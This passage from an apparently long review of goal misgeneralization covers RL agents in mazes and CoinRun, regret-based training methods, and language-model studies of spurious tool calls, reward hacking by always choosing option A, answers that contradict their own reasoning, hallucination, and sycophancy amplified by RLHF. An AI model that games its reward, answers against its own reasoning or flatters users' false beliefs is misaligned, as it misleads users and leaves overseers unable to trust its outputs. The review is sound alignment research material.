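For the 40%, the advantage of treatment 1 is known, and it adds 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to the average. Nobody has seen how the other 60% respond at that blood pressure, so the AI may estimate that they add anything from −0.6 to +0.6. Its estimate of the total advantage could therefore be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8, and the observer cannot predict which treatment it will choose. With 90% of the training patients at this blood pressure, the range would have been 0.35 to 0.55, and the observer could have ruled out treatment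 0.

Bellot and colleagues prove when such bounds are enough to rule out a choice. Observation is most useful when situations like the new one were common in training. Training never included a red line beside a yellow gem, and the observer did not know the agent's goal in the maze that had both.

### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young tried to predict an agent's preferences from the goals used to train it. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, w, and simulates how training would change them. Each object has a list φ with an entry for each of the ten features, which is 1 if the object has the feature and 0 if it does not. The value of the object to the agent is

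v = φ · Sw.

The diagonal entries of the saliency matrix S determine how quickly the agent learns to value each feature. The other entries allow for confusion between features, where training on one changes the value of another. With one object in the maze, the agent chooses it with probability e^v / (1 + e^v). With two objects, the probability of choosing each is its e^v divided by 1 plus the sum of both objects' e^v, where the 1 stands for choosing neither.

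The simulation changes w step by step so that the agent becomes more likely to choose the training goal. It also includes a bonus for randomness, with strength τ, which stops the goal's value from growing without limit. If there is no distractor, the value settles at 1/τ, and the final numbers are

w = w₀ + [(1/τ − φ · Sw₀) / |Sᵀφ|²] Sᵀφ,

where w₀ is the starting point. In geometry, this is a projection. Many settings of w would give the goal a value of 1/τ, and training moves w to the nearest one. If w₀ is zero, the value of any other object φ′ is

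(1/τ) × (φ′ · SSᵀφ) / |Sᵀφ|².

The fraction measures how similar the object is to the goal, giving more weight to salient features.

Suppose every shape has a salience of 2, every colour has a salience of 1, and there is no confusion between features. If the goal is a red cross, Sᵀφ has an entry of 1 for red and 2 for cross, and its squared length is 1² + 2² = 5. A blue cross shares only the shape, so it gets 2²/5 = 4/5 of the goal's value. A red ring shares only the colour, so it gets 1/5. Shape counts four times as much as colour, although it is only twice as salient, for the same reason that the strong feature had a squared advantage in the earlier gradient descent calculation.

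The same numbers show what happens with two goals. The table gives the value of each feature as a share of 1/τ.

| Training goals | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

In the second row, training on the red diamond gives red a value of 0.20 and diamond 0.80. The red cross therefore starts at 0.20, leaving 0.80 for the second stage to add. Red gets a fifth of this (0.16) and cross gets four fifths (0.64). The value of diamond stays the same because the second stage has no diamonds. The model thus reproduces the findings that the earlier goal persists, the shared feature gets stronger, and the new feature is learned more weakly. The third row shows the effect of order. If the goals shared no feature, the second would start from zero and order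 would make no difference.

Brown and Young estimated S from the agents' choices, using the same matrix for all 298 agents. In their estimates, cross has about twice the strength of red, while diamond is somewhat weaker than red. With these estimates and w₀ at zero, the similarity formula gives cross about 67% of a red cross's value but diamond only about 44% of a red diamond's. The model can therefore account for both the agent that preferred crosses to red objects and the one that preferred red objects to diamonds.

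### How well the predictions work

The full model predicted which object an agent preferred in 87.71% of the pairs with a clear preference. Leaving out the episodes in which the agent reached neither object reduced this to 79.03%. Both figures come from the data Brown and Young used to fit the model, but the model did almost as well on training histories they had held back. A model fitted only to agents with one goal also predicted the choices of agents with two goals far better than chance.

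The evidence that the order of training matters is weaker. A version of the model that used only the last goal was right in 77.28% of cases, so earlier goals clearly had an effect. But a version that assumed both goals were trained at the same time was right in 87.10%, almost as good as the full model. Brown and Young conclude that order explains a relatively small part of the variation in preferences, and that their model may not yet capture its effect properly.

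The researchers used one network design, one training algorithm, one type of maze and at most two training stages, and they trained each agent with a single random seed. They argue that having many similar training histories partly makes up for the single seed. That may be true for average preferences, but similar histories would not reveal the kind of rare agent that Ramanauskas and Şimşek found among 512. The model also assumes that an object's value is the sum of its features' values, which suits objects that combine a colour with a shape but may not suit more complicated goals.

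Researchers can use the method to predict which proxy an agent will learn from a new training history, but only after they have trained many other agents in the same kind of environment and tested their preferences. They must also list the possible features in advance. A list of colours and shapes would not have helped them predict the CoinRun agent's behaviour, because "move right" is not a property of the coin.

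## Breaking the correlation during training

Developers who cannot predict which proxy an agent will learn can still try to make pursuing a proxy earn less reward than pursuing the intended goal. They can train the agent in situations where the two require different behaviour, such as CoinRun levels with the coin away from the right-hand end.

Levels where the cheese is not in the corner are counterexamples to the correlation. A mouse that goes to the corner in these levels finds it empty, but doesn't learn from this where to go instead. Counterexamples therefore have to be common enough for the mouse to reach the cheese by chance many times before training ends.

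### How many counterexamples it takes

Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents that differed only in how often the coin was placed randomly during training. Placing it randomly in just 2% of training levels, or about 2,000 of the usual 100,000, greatly reduced how often the agents ran past a moved coin. Raising the percentage reduced this further. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later described 2% as enough to prevent the failure, a slightly stronger claim than the original.

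Shah and colleagues also trained CoinRun agents on more varied levels and found that this prevented the failure. In their game with apples, shields and monsters, longer training episodes were enough, without new levels. The agent that kept collecting useless shields had trained on 25-step episodes. An agent trained on 100-step episodes often outlived the monsters, so it learned what to do once they were gone. In 200-step tests, it behaved almost exactly like an agent trained on 200-step episodes.

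Breaking the correlation helped less in the maze. Langosco's team varied the size of the upper-right region where the cheese could appear during training. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. The team found this somewhat surprising, because the corner was no longer a perfect proxy.

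Varying the cheese's position a little replaced one location proxy with a looser one, which makes the result less surprising. In a region five squares wide, the cheese is in the exact corner in only about one level in 25, so nearly every level is a counterexample to "go to the corner square". But a mouse can still do well by going to the upper right and then looking for cheese, and none of its training levels counts strongly against that.

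Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured the effect of making counterexamples rarer. In three grid worlds, they varied the share of training levels that were counterexamples from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with 0% and 100% for comparison. They first trained agents with domain randomization, the ordinary method of drawing levels at random from a fixed distribution, then tested them on levels from the generator that had produced the counterexamples. The last column gives the rough share of training levels that had to be counterexamples before ordinary training produced agents that did well.

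| Environment | Proxy goal | Counterexample | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese anywhere in the maze | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish in different places | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Collect keys as well as chests | 10 keys and 3 chests, instead of 3 keys and 10 chests | 10% |

Agents trained with fewer counterexamples than this still did well on ordinary levels. On the counterexamples, they scored poorly on the intended goal but well on the proxy, so they had kept their skills but were using them to pursue the wrong goal.

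### Why the thresholds differ

The threshold was 1% in one small maze and 10% in another, so no single percentage is reliable across environments. Abdel Sadek's team did not isolate the cause of the difference, but the rules of the games and some of the team's additional experiments suggest several possible explanations.

The number of counterexamples needed to remove a proxy may depend on how much reward the agent loses by following it, with smaller losses requiring more counterexamples. In Cheese on a Dish, the episode ends when the mouse reaches either object, so a mouse that goes to an empty dish loses all of the episode's reward. In Keys and Chests, a mouse that gathers too many keys may still open the chests later. It loses a little reward through discounting, and loses a whole chest's reward only if the episode reaches its limit of 128 steps.

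The corner was harder to unlearn than the dish, perhaps because the ordinary levels teach different skills. In Cheese on a Dish, the two objects lie together at a random place, so the mouse learns to reach any part of the maze, and a counterexample only has to teach it which object to go to. In Cheese in the Corner, the mouse practices reaching only one place, so the counterexamples have to teach it both to look for the cheese and to reach it. This is an inference from the design of the levels, and no experiment has tested it. Lost reward does not explain the difference, because the mouse gets nothing for going to either a dish without cheese or an empty corner.

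The threshold also depends on how available the proxy is. The mouse receives the maze as a stack of grids, each marking the positions of one kind of thing. In the main experiments, one grid showed the cheese, and the researchers used six identical grids for the dish to make it easier to rely on. With only one grid for the dish, ordinary training was fairly robust even with very few counterexamples. Extra copies made it much more prone to failure. The copies add no information, so their effect shows that availability itself can influence which goal an agent learns from reward.

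Longer training helped, but was not always enough. In Cheese on a Dish, agents trained with 0.1% counterexamples still misgeneralized after the standard 200 million steps, but gradually stopped with further training. When counterexamples were even rarer, agents trained for 1,500 million steps still did worse than most of the regret-based methods described below did in 200 million.

Several things could explain why CoinRun needed only about 2%. The CoinRun agent often runs into a misplaced coin by accident, so it collects many of the rewards it needs to learn from. Langosco's team also used a learning rate ten times the grid-world rate, which may have let rare experiences change the policy more. The two teams also measured success differently, so the percentages are not strictly comparable.

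### A game between the policy and a chooser of levels

If a developer knows which levels are counterexamples, the remedy is simply to include more of them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose a method for developers who do not know. It relies on regret, which for a single level is

G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ).

A mouse that goes to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when the cheese is elsewhere. A program can therefore find counterexamples by searching for levels with high regret, and its designer doesn't have to specify that corners or cheese matter.

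This turns training into a game with two sides. A program chooses the distribution of levels, Λ, that gives the current policy the most regret, and the training algorithm changes the policy to reduce that regret. The aim is a policy that solves

min_π max_Λ G(π; Λ),

where G(π; Λ) is the average regret over the distribution. Researchers call this objective minimax expected regret.

The earlier example of a mouse that can average 0.95 in any maze shows how this differs from ordinary training. Suppose 1% of the training mazes have cheese outside the corner, and compare three mice:

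| Mouse | Regret with cheese in the corner | Regret with cheese elsewhere | Average regret in training | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks the cheese perfectly | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Seeks the cheese with small mistakes | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Goes to the corner perfectly | 0 | 0.95 | 0.0095 | 0.95 |

The corner-seeking mouse does better on average than the slightly clumsy cheese-seeker, but far worse in the worst case, because the program can always choose mazes where the cheese isn't in the corner.

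When Abdel Sadek's team had the program choose the levels with the lowest return instead of the highest regret, it filled its collection with mazes in which walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. For most training distributions, about 80% of the chosen mazes were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of the mazes with cheese in the corner that the generator produced. The agents received so little reward that they did badly even on ordinary levels. An unsolvable maze has no regret, since no policy could do better there, so a program that maximizes regret would not favor it.

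### Theorem 2

While Theorem 1 shows that ordinary training may return a proxy-seeking policy when counterexamples are rare, Theorem 2 gives a guarantee for minimax regret:

If a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, its expected return after the shift is within ε of the best possible.

The result holds for any proxy and any share of counterexamples before or after the shift. The proof has three steps.

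1. Some policy has zero regret everywhere. The theorem assumes that the agent can see which level it is in, so a single policy can follow the best course in each one. The lowest achievable worst-case regret is therefore 0.
2. A policy within ε of that minimum has a worst-case regret of at most ε.
3. The levels that the agent meets after training follow one of the distributions that the program could have chosen. The policy's regret there cannot exceed its worst-case regret, so it is also at most ε.

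The argument does not involve the proxy. A policy that does nearly as well as possible in every level cannot be pursuing anything that greatly reduces its reward in any of them. Conversely, a policy that stays within ε of the best return under every possible distribution must have a worst-case regret within ε of the minimum. A developer who wants protection against all shifts is therefore looking for exactly these policies, whatever training method produces them.

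If the program that chooses the levels falls short of the maximum regret by at most η, the guaranteed bound rises from ε to ε + η.

Hidden information can weaken the guarantee further. For example, a level might have two identical doors, with cheese behind one of them, and let the mouse open only one. The mouse can do no better than guess, so if the cheese is worth 1, its worst-case regret is at least 0.5 however well it is trained. Once its regret in all other levels is below 0.5, reducing it further does not improve the minimax objective. After a shift to levels without doors, the guarantee is then only that the mouse's return is within ε + 0.5 of the best possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to a refined version of the objective that could address this.

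### Finding high-regret levels in practice

No program can check every possible maze, so practical methods keep a collection of promising levels and update it during training. Abdel Sadek's team tested two of these methods.

The version of prioritized level replay used in the experiments alternates between search rounds and training rounds. In a search round, the agent plays new levels from the ordinary training distribution without training on them. The program estimates the agent's regret on each level and stores the levels with the highest estimates, up to 4,096 of them. In a training round, the agent plays stored levels, PPO updates the policy, and the program revises its regret estimates. A level stays stored only while the agent still does badly on it compared with what seems possible.

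ACCEL, short for "adversarially compounding complexity by editing levels", adds a third step, in which it makes altered copies of the levels it has just used for training and keeps those with high estimated regret. In the main experiments, each copy had twelve small random changes, such as an added wall or a new starting square for the mouse. The changes never moved the cheese, so ACCEL could not turn an ordinary level into a counterexample. But it could turn one rare counterexample into many similar ones.

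Both methods require the best possible return in a level, and the researchers compared two ways of obtaining it. The oracle score uses the exact value. In the cheese mazes, this only requires finding the shortest path, but in Keys and Chests it requires comparing 21,600 orders in which the mouse could collect keys and open chests. An exact calculation is possible in a toy game but not in most real tasks, so the second score estimates the best possible return as the highest return the agent has ever achieved in that level, then subtracts the agent's current average there.

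In most cases, both methods trained on counterexamples far more often than they occurred in the underlying distribution, and their agents pursued the intended goal even when counterexamples were too rare for ordinary training to succeed. In Cheese in the Corner, every combination of method and score succeeded with 1% counterexamples, while ordinary training needed 10%. ACCEL with the oracle score did well in all three environments even when only one level in 100,000 was a counterexample. Prioritized level replay with the estimated score was the least robust of the regret-based combinations overall.

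Both sets of runs used the same amount of training, but the regret-based runs took about twice as long because the agent also had to play levels that only served to estimate regret. When the researchers tested policies from these runs in one maze with the cheese in 122 different positions, some policies failed at certain positions although they did well elsewhere.

### When the regret estimate is wrong

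In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the estimated score did worse than ordinary training. The estimate assumes the agent has at some point come close to the best possible return in a level. This is a poor assumption when chests are scarce, because the agent is unlikely to open all of them by luck.

Suppose a level has ten keys and three chests, and the agent wastes so much time on keys that it has never opened more than one chest. Its best and average returns are both about 1, so its estimated regret is about 0, but its true regret is close to 2. In a level with ten chests, the agent's results may vary more between attempts, so the gap between its best and average returns can be large even if its true regret is small. The program then keeps the wrong levels. This seems to have hurt ACCEL more than prioritized level replay because ACCEL also made copies of those levels.

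If an agent never happens to reach the better outcome, the critic and the regret estimate receive no evidence that it exists. The oracle score avoids this problem because it is calculated from the map of the level, regardless of what the agent has done. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that a separate policy trained to estimate the best return, or a critic's predictions, could replace the oracle score.

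### Inferring two rewards and asking which is right

The regret method requires a reward in the counterexamples. Armstrong and colleagues tried to remove this requirement with ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), which uses new levels without telling the agent whether it has succeeded.

After the usual CoinRun training, the agent explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, moving mainly to the right, and recorded images from the first 50 steps of each. ACE compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training. It produced two candidate reward functions that fit the training data but differed on the new images. One rewarded reaching the right-hand end, and the other rewarded reaching the coin.

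A person could then compare one high-scoring image for each candidate and choose the one that showed success. After this single choice, the agent trained briefly on levels with moved coins, using the chosen reward function, and reached the 71.70% mentioned earlier, compared with 59.13% for the agent without ACE. Another version, trained on the average of the two candidate rewards with no human choice, reached 65.42%. The agent with the chosen reward also turned back for the coin in the level where the ordinary agent had jumped endlessly against the wall, which is better evidence of coin-seeking than the percentages alone.

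The result comes from the company that owns ACE and covers only one game with one well-known proxy. The agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins. The paper doesn't include an agent trained with the true reward on moved coins, which would show how many of those misses were due to the goal and how many to a lack of skill. Two candidates may also be too few in a more complex task, because choosing the better image doesn't help if neither candidate matches the intended goal.

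ACE is one of a family of methods that keep several explanations of the training data instead of one. Shah and colleagues discuss a more cautious version, in which a system asks a person to decide whenever its candidate solutions disagree. They note that this can make a system too conservative, because with enough candidates, at least one will disagree with the others on almost every decision.

### Feedback from a language model

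A language model could replace the person who compares outcomes. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (Nait El Barj and Sautory, 2024) tested this in the maze with cheese in the upper right, using regions up to ten squares wide.

They trained an agent with the ordinary reward for two thirds of its 75 million steps, then paused and gave GPT-4 Turbo a description of the task and a sample of 300 recorded runs. They asked it how the training set-up might lead the agent to generalize its goal badly. In 80% of the queries, it pointed out that the training mazes did not separate the cheese from its location. It also suggested moving the cheese around.

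Nait El Barj and Sautory followed the suggestion, but only to collect opinions. They recorded 158 runs of the agent in mazes with cheese anywhere and formed 1,800 pairs from mazes of equal size. GPT-4 Turbo then judged which run in each pair was better. It tended to favour whichever run came second, so they asked about every pair twice, in both orders, and averaged the answers. From these preferences they trained a reward model, a network R that scores each step of a run. The model predicts that the judge will prefer run A to run B with probability

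e^(R(A)) / (e^(R(A)) + e^(R(B))),

where R(A) and R(B) are the total scores of the two runs. The agent spent the last third of its training back in the original mazes, with the reward model in place of the ordinary reward.

For seven region sizes, this agent earned more reward in tests with cheese anywhere than an agent trained throughout with the ordinary reward. For three other sizes, the two earned about the same. The gain was largest for a region four squares wide, and there was no gain when the cheese was always in one square during training.

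The lack of improvement shows the main weakness of the design. The reward model had learned from mazes with cheese in many places, but the agent never trained in those mazes. If the cheese is always in the corner, a mouse that seeks the corner earns full reward even when the reward function tracks cheese perfectly. Replacing the reward helped only when the cheese's position already varied somewhat in the training mazes. It is less clear why the new reward did better than the old one with regions of intermediate size, since the old one also rewarded the agent only for reaching the cheese.

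Nait El Barj and Sautory acknowledge that training directly in the suggested mazes would have been the straightforward solution. They assumed that developers cannot obtain the true reward there or cannot change the training environment. That may happen in practice, but their experiment needed the new mazes anyway to produce runs for GPT-4 Turbo to compare.

The 80% figure also needs some caution. The researchers told the model that they were worried about goal generalization, and people had discussed this maze online before GPT-4 Turbo existed. The model may have recognized the example. GPT-4 Turbo gave useful judgments about a task it could not perform itself, and that result is more likely to carry over to other settings.

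### Proxies that nobody thought of

These results may not help with a proxy that nobody has noticed. In every successful case, the agent or its judge met situations in which the proxy and the intended goal required different behaviour. The experimenters could arrange this because they had created the correlation themselves. Shah and colleagues say a core difficulty is that developers would have to anticipate every relevant kind of variation before deployment, which developers often fail to do even in image classification.

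Some features never vary in training because they have not varied in the world. In a hypothetical example from Shah's team, an AI assistant learns to schedule a user's meetings before a pandemic, when she always meets her friends in restaurants. It could learn the goal of booking restaurants rather than the goal of arranging meetings she would like, since both fit its training data equally well. Peace between major powers and cheap clean water are other conditions that might hold throughout training and change later.

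The regret method answers part of this objection. A developer does not have to know that the proxy exists, because pursuing any proxy produces regret wherever it loses reward. The method can also work when the original training distribution contains no counterexamples. In one such case, Abdel Sadek's team allowed ACCEL's edits to move the cheese, and ACCEL found counterexamples and prevented the failure.

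But the edits could move the cheese only because a programmer had made its position adjustable. If the program has no setting for the coin's position, no search through its levels will find one where the coin has moved. Theorem 2 applies to every shift within the space of levels, but not to situations outside it. So instead of listing proxies, designers have to build a sufficiently varied simulator. This is easier, since one setting for the coin's position exposes every proxy that depends on it, but someone still has to decide what can vary. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that learned simulators could cover a very wide range of situations. They also expect more capable AI systems to be better at finding high-regret levels, so the search might improve along with the agents it is meant to correct.

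The method also assumes that the reward is correct in the levels it finds, and searching for regret could make a faulty reward more harmful. Suppose a programming error gives the mouse a large reward for touching a certain arrangement of walls. A mouse that fetches the cheese then has high regret in every maze with that arrangement, because it could have scored more. The method would select those mazes and train the mouse to exploit the error, which ordinary training might rarely encounter. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave it to future work to find methods that treat the intended goal as uncertain in such unusual cases.

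If developers cannot produce the counterexamples in advance, an agent could keep learning after deployment from those it encounters. Shah and colleagues tried this in a grid world where the agent gets reward for chopping down trees, which grow back more slowly when few are left. The agent was unskilled at first, so getting better at chopping always increased its reward. Once it was skilled, it usually cut down every tree and got almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. When the researchers changed the game so that trees could not grow back after the last one was gone, the agent still cut them all down, and further learning could not restore them.

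## Shortcuts in language models trained by reinforcement learning

The game agents described so far started from random parameters and learned nearly everything from reward. A language model first learns to predict an enormous amount of text, in a stage called pretraining, before reinforcement learning begins. During reinforcement learning, its observation is the text so far and its action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It usually receives a reward only after it completes the answer. If a shortcut earns as much reward as the intended rule on every training question, the reward can't distinguish between them, just as it couldn't in a maze.

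### Needless questions

In 2022, Shah and colleagues gave an early example in a language model. They showed Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked dialogues about sums such as j + o − 6. In each, the computer asked for the values of two unknown letters, then gave the answer. Gopher handled new sums with one or three unknowns correctly. When a sum had none, such as 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering, although its instructions were to give the value once all variables were known. The ten dialogues fit both a rule of asking for whatever is missing and a rule of asking at least one question first.

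But those dialogues were part of Gopher's prompt, and its parameters did not change. This case shows that a language model can pick up the wrong rule from ambiguous examples, but it is not evidence about how reward affects a model.

Shah and colleagues also discuss a model that did learn from reward, OpenAI's InstructGPT, which gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. They do not decide between two explanations. Its training may have included few harmful requests, in which case "give an informative answer" would have earned as much reward as "give an informative answer unless it does harm". Or the people who rated its answers may have rewarded such advice, because OpenAI had told them to put helpfulness first.

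### A tag that triggers searches

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) created the ambiguity deliberately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems. The model could search the web or run Python code. It received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, whatever tools it used.

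In each training run, Yang's team added an irrelevant tag to all the factual questions and none of the mathematics problems. "Search when the question needs a fact" and "search when you see the tag" therefore led to the same searches during training. To tell the two rules apart, the team gave the trained model mathematics problems with and without the tag. The table shows how often it searched.

| Tag used in training | DeepMath, with tag | DeepMath, without | GSM8K, with tag | GSM8K, without |
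|---|---|---|---|---|
| A web index number given as the source | 22.6% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 0.9% |
| An instruction to put the answer between markers | 23.4% | 1.7% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| The word "reference" in brackets | 9.5% | 1.8% | 21.3% | 1.2% |

The training problems came from DeepMath. GSM8K is a set of school-level word problems that the model did not train on. Adding a tag raised searches by up to 39.2 percentage points in models trained with tags, compared with at most 1.8 points in models trained on the same questions without them.

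These searches can be hard to notice because a model can ignore what it finds and still answer correctly. Accuracy on GSM8K was 83.0% with the web index number and 84.4% without it. The answer-marker instruction lowered accuracy more, from 93.4% to 81.6%.

Yang and colleagues then reversed the experiment. They put tags that suggested programming, such as a Python notebook header, on the mathematics problems and checked whether the model ran needless Python code on factual questions. The tags affected the model barely more than they affected models trained without them.

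The model had learned more about using search than about using Python. Over 30 training steps, accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%. Yang's team therefore suggest that a tag becomes a trigger only for a tool that the model has learned to use well. This is plausible given the training method, GRPO, a relative of PPO that has no critic. GRPO samples several answers to the same question (eight here) and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Searching often determines whether a factual answer is right, so training reinforces searches made while the tag is present. If running Python did not raise the score, training would have done little to reinforce it.

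Another possible explanation is that the programming tags were weaker cues, which Yang and colleagues tested by swapping the tags. Needless use of Python still barely changed when search tags accompanied the mathematics problems. When programming tags accompanied the factual questions, needless searches rose by at most 3.5 points, even though the model had learned to search. A strong effect therefore required both a tool the model had learned to use and a tag whose meaning suited that tool. No run combined a programming tag with a well-learned Python tool, so the evidence about competence still comes from comparing two different tools on two kinds of question.

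Eliminating the effect took many counterexamples. With the answer-marker instruction, the effect on DeepMath was 21.7 points when every tagged training question was factual, 11.7 when 20% were mathematical, and zero when 30% were. In CoinRun, about 2% was enough. One likely reason for the difference is that a needless search doesn't reduce the model's reward unless it makes the answer wrong, so a tagged mathematics problem is often not a distinguishing case.

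Yang's team also tried penalizing unnecessary searches. A second language model, GPT-5 Nano, judged whether each tool call was necessary, and each unnecessary call subtracted 0.5 from the reward, so a correct answer with one unnecessary search earned 0.5 instead of 1. The search rate on tagged mathematics problems fell to 0.3% or less, with no loss of accuracy on those problems.

The reason this worked is unclear. All the tagged questions in training were still factual, so a model that searched whenever it saw the tag would still have earned the same total reward as one that searched whenever a question was factual. The judge may have decided that many factual questions needed no search, making the tag a poor predictor of when searching was rewarded. Or the penalty may have discouraged searching in general. Yang and colleagues report these models' results only on mathematics, so we cannot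 tell whether the models still searched when they needed to.

The study used one model, 1,000 questions, artificial tags and one random seed per run. The gap between 39.2 points and almost nothing is probably too large to be due to the seed, but the sharp drop between 20% and 30% counterexamples might be.

### Always choosing A

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) describe a closer counterpart of CoinRun in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They turned 1,266 GSM8K problems into multiple-choice questions and always made option A the correct one. Only correct answers were rewarded, but a model could earn the reward either by solving the problem or by choosing A. They trained ten models from three families with GRPO, using three seeds, and tested them on 135 new problems with the options shuffled.

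Many of the smaller models learned to choose A. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose it 99% of the time and got about 26% of the answers right, which is close to guessing. When trained with shuffled options, the same model got about 67% right, and Llama 3.1-8B got 82% rather than 31%. GRPO cannot correct this habit once all the sampled answers to a question are A, because they all earn the same reward for correctness and none of them beats the average.

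A model's written reasoning helps show whether it learned a wrong goal or lost a skill. In one example, Qwen2.5-3B correctly worked out that one juice box cost $2 more than another, but it chose option A when option D was 2. A strict check of the final number found correct reasoning followed by a wrong choice in 19% of this model's test answers, and a language-model judge found it in 66%. With shuffled training, the figures were 0% and 6%. The two measures are too far apart to establish how common the mismatch was, but both rose sharply. In the smallest models they rose little or not at all, so those models may have lost some of their ability to do the sums or never had much.

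The reward covered only the chosen option and the format of the answer, not the reasoning. In *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, Chang and Geng (2026) prove a general version of this point for questions of cause and effect. If a hidden factor causes both X and Y, a reward that depends only on X and Y gives no reason to reject the mistaken belief that X causes Y. Like the earlier proofs, theirs does not predict what a model will learn, and they did not train a language model with reinforcement learning.

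Mishra's training schedule probably favoured the shortcut. In the first stage, the models gave only a letter, and in the second they gave the letter before their reasoning, so they couldn't work out the answer in writing before choosing. By the time the reasoning came first, "choose A" could already have been earning full reward. A schedule that started with the reasoning might have produced fewer collapses.

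The preference for A carried over to other questions. On 50 questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, the Qwen2.5-1.5B models chose A 72–80% of the time, compared with 24–32% after shuffled training. Mishra and colleagues also asked for career advice, with "earning money by killing people" as option A and honest work as option B. The model picked killing in 84% of 50 attempts. When they swapped the options, it never picked killing, so it was choosing by letter rather than content.

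Another 200 training steps with shuffled answer options fixed some models but not others. Two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A on about 84% of the MMLU questions, much as the maze agents kept pursuing an earlier goal.

### Always giving an answer

In these two studies the researchers planted the shortcut. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, examined one that arises in ordinary training on mathematics. Because every problem in that training has an answer, a model that solves the solvable problems and otherwise admits that it doesn't know earns no more reward than a model that always gives an answer.

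The researchers trained four models on about 40,000 competition problems. To create counterexamples, they had another model remove or blur essential information in some problems, and they rewarded the reply "I don't know" to these. The table shows how often the trained models replied that they didn't know when a question had no answer.

| Model | Mathematics: ordinary training | Mathematics: 10% unanswerable | Factual questions: ordinary training | Factual questions: 10% unanswerable |
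|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 73% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% | 90% | 9% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 75% | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 1% | 16% | 35% |

All four models had admitted ignorance more often before the ordinary training. The counterexamples restored this behaviour in the three larger models, though their accuracy on problems that did have answers usually fell by a few points.

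However, the ordinary reward discouraged admitting ignorance on problems that had an answer but were too hard for the model, because a guess sometimes earned 1 and "I don't know" always earned 0. Some of the overconfidence may therefore come from this misspecified reward instead of from a shortcut.

### Reward models that score the wrong feature

A program can check a numerical answer, but not whether an essay or a piece of advice is good. Developers therefore often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, like the one in the cheese maze that learned from GPT-4 Turbo's judgments. They then train the language model, or policy, on the reward model's scores, so either model can learn a shortcut.

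In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) looked for shortcuts in four reward models trained on the same collection of human choices. They used a language model to rewrite answers to be longer, more like a list, fuller of jargon, more flattering or vaguer, changing as little else as possible. Three people then judged each of 100 pairs of answers per feature. On average, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices but +0.36 with the reward models' choices. The reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time on jargon and vagueness, but only about 15% of the time on lists, because people liked lists too.

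Some of these features predicted people's choices in the training data, so the reward models could learn to use them. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one answer used a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. Jargon may often accompany real expertise, but adding it to an answer doesn't add expertise. Length and lists are also highly available features, since a network can detect them without understanding the answer.

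Bharadwaj and colleagues tried the usual remedy of adding counterexamples, here pairs in which the answer with the exaggerated feature was worse. Further training on these pairs reduced the average disagreement with people only from 39.4% to 32.5%.

### How the policy inherits the feature

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how a policy picks up such a feature from its reward. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief. Training usually limits how far the policy may drift from the model it started as, called the base model. Under this limit, the ideal result is

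π(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) × e^(β r(x, y)),

where x is the prompt, y is an answer, r is its score and β is the strength of the optimisation. Training does not invent new answers in this idealised picture. It makes high-scoring ones more common.

Suppose the base model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and agreement scores 1 point more than correction. With β = 1, agreement has a weight of 0.3 × 2.72 = 0.82 and correction has a weight of 0.7, so the trained policy agrees 54% of the time. With β = 2, it agrees 76% of the time. If the base model agreed only 1% of the time, β = 1 would raise this to less than 3%. Training therefore adds little agreement when the base model strongly favors the correct answer.

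Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above correction. They took factual questions and added a user's wrong guess or a challenge to a correct answer. For each resulting prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with public reward models. Agreement scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. They then had a language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers rose, sycophancy became more common on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and less common on the others.

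The reward model and the policy fail for different reasons. If the reward model learned from sound human choices but scores empty jargon highly, it has misgeneralised, like the CoinRun agent. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) calls this "reward model misgeneralization". The policy fills its answers with jargon because the reward model gives those answers high scores, so the policy's reward is misspecified.

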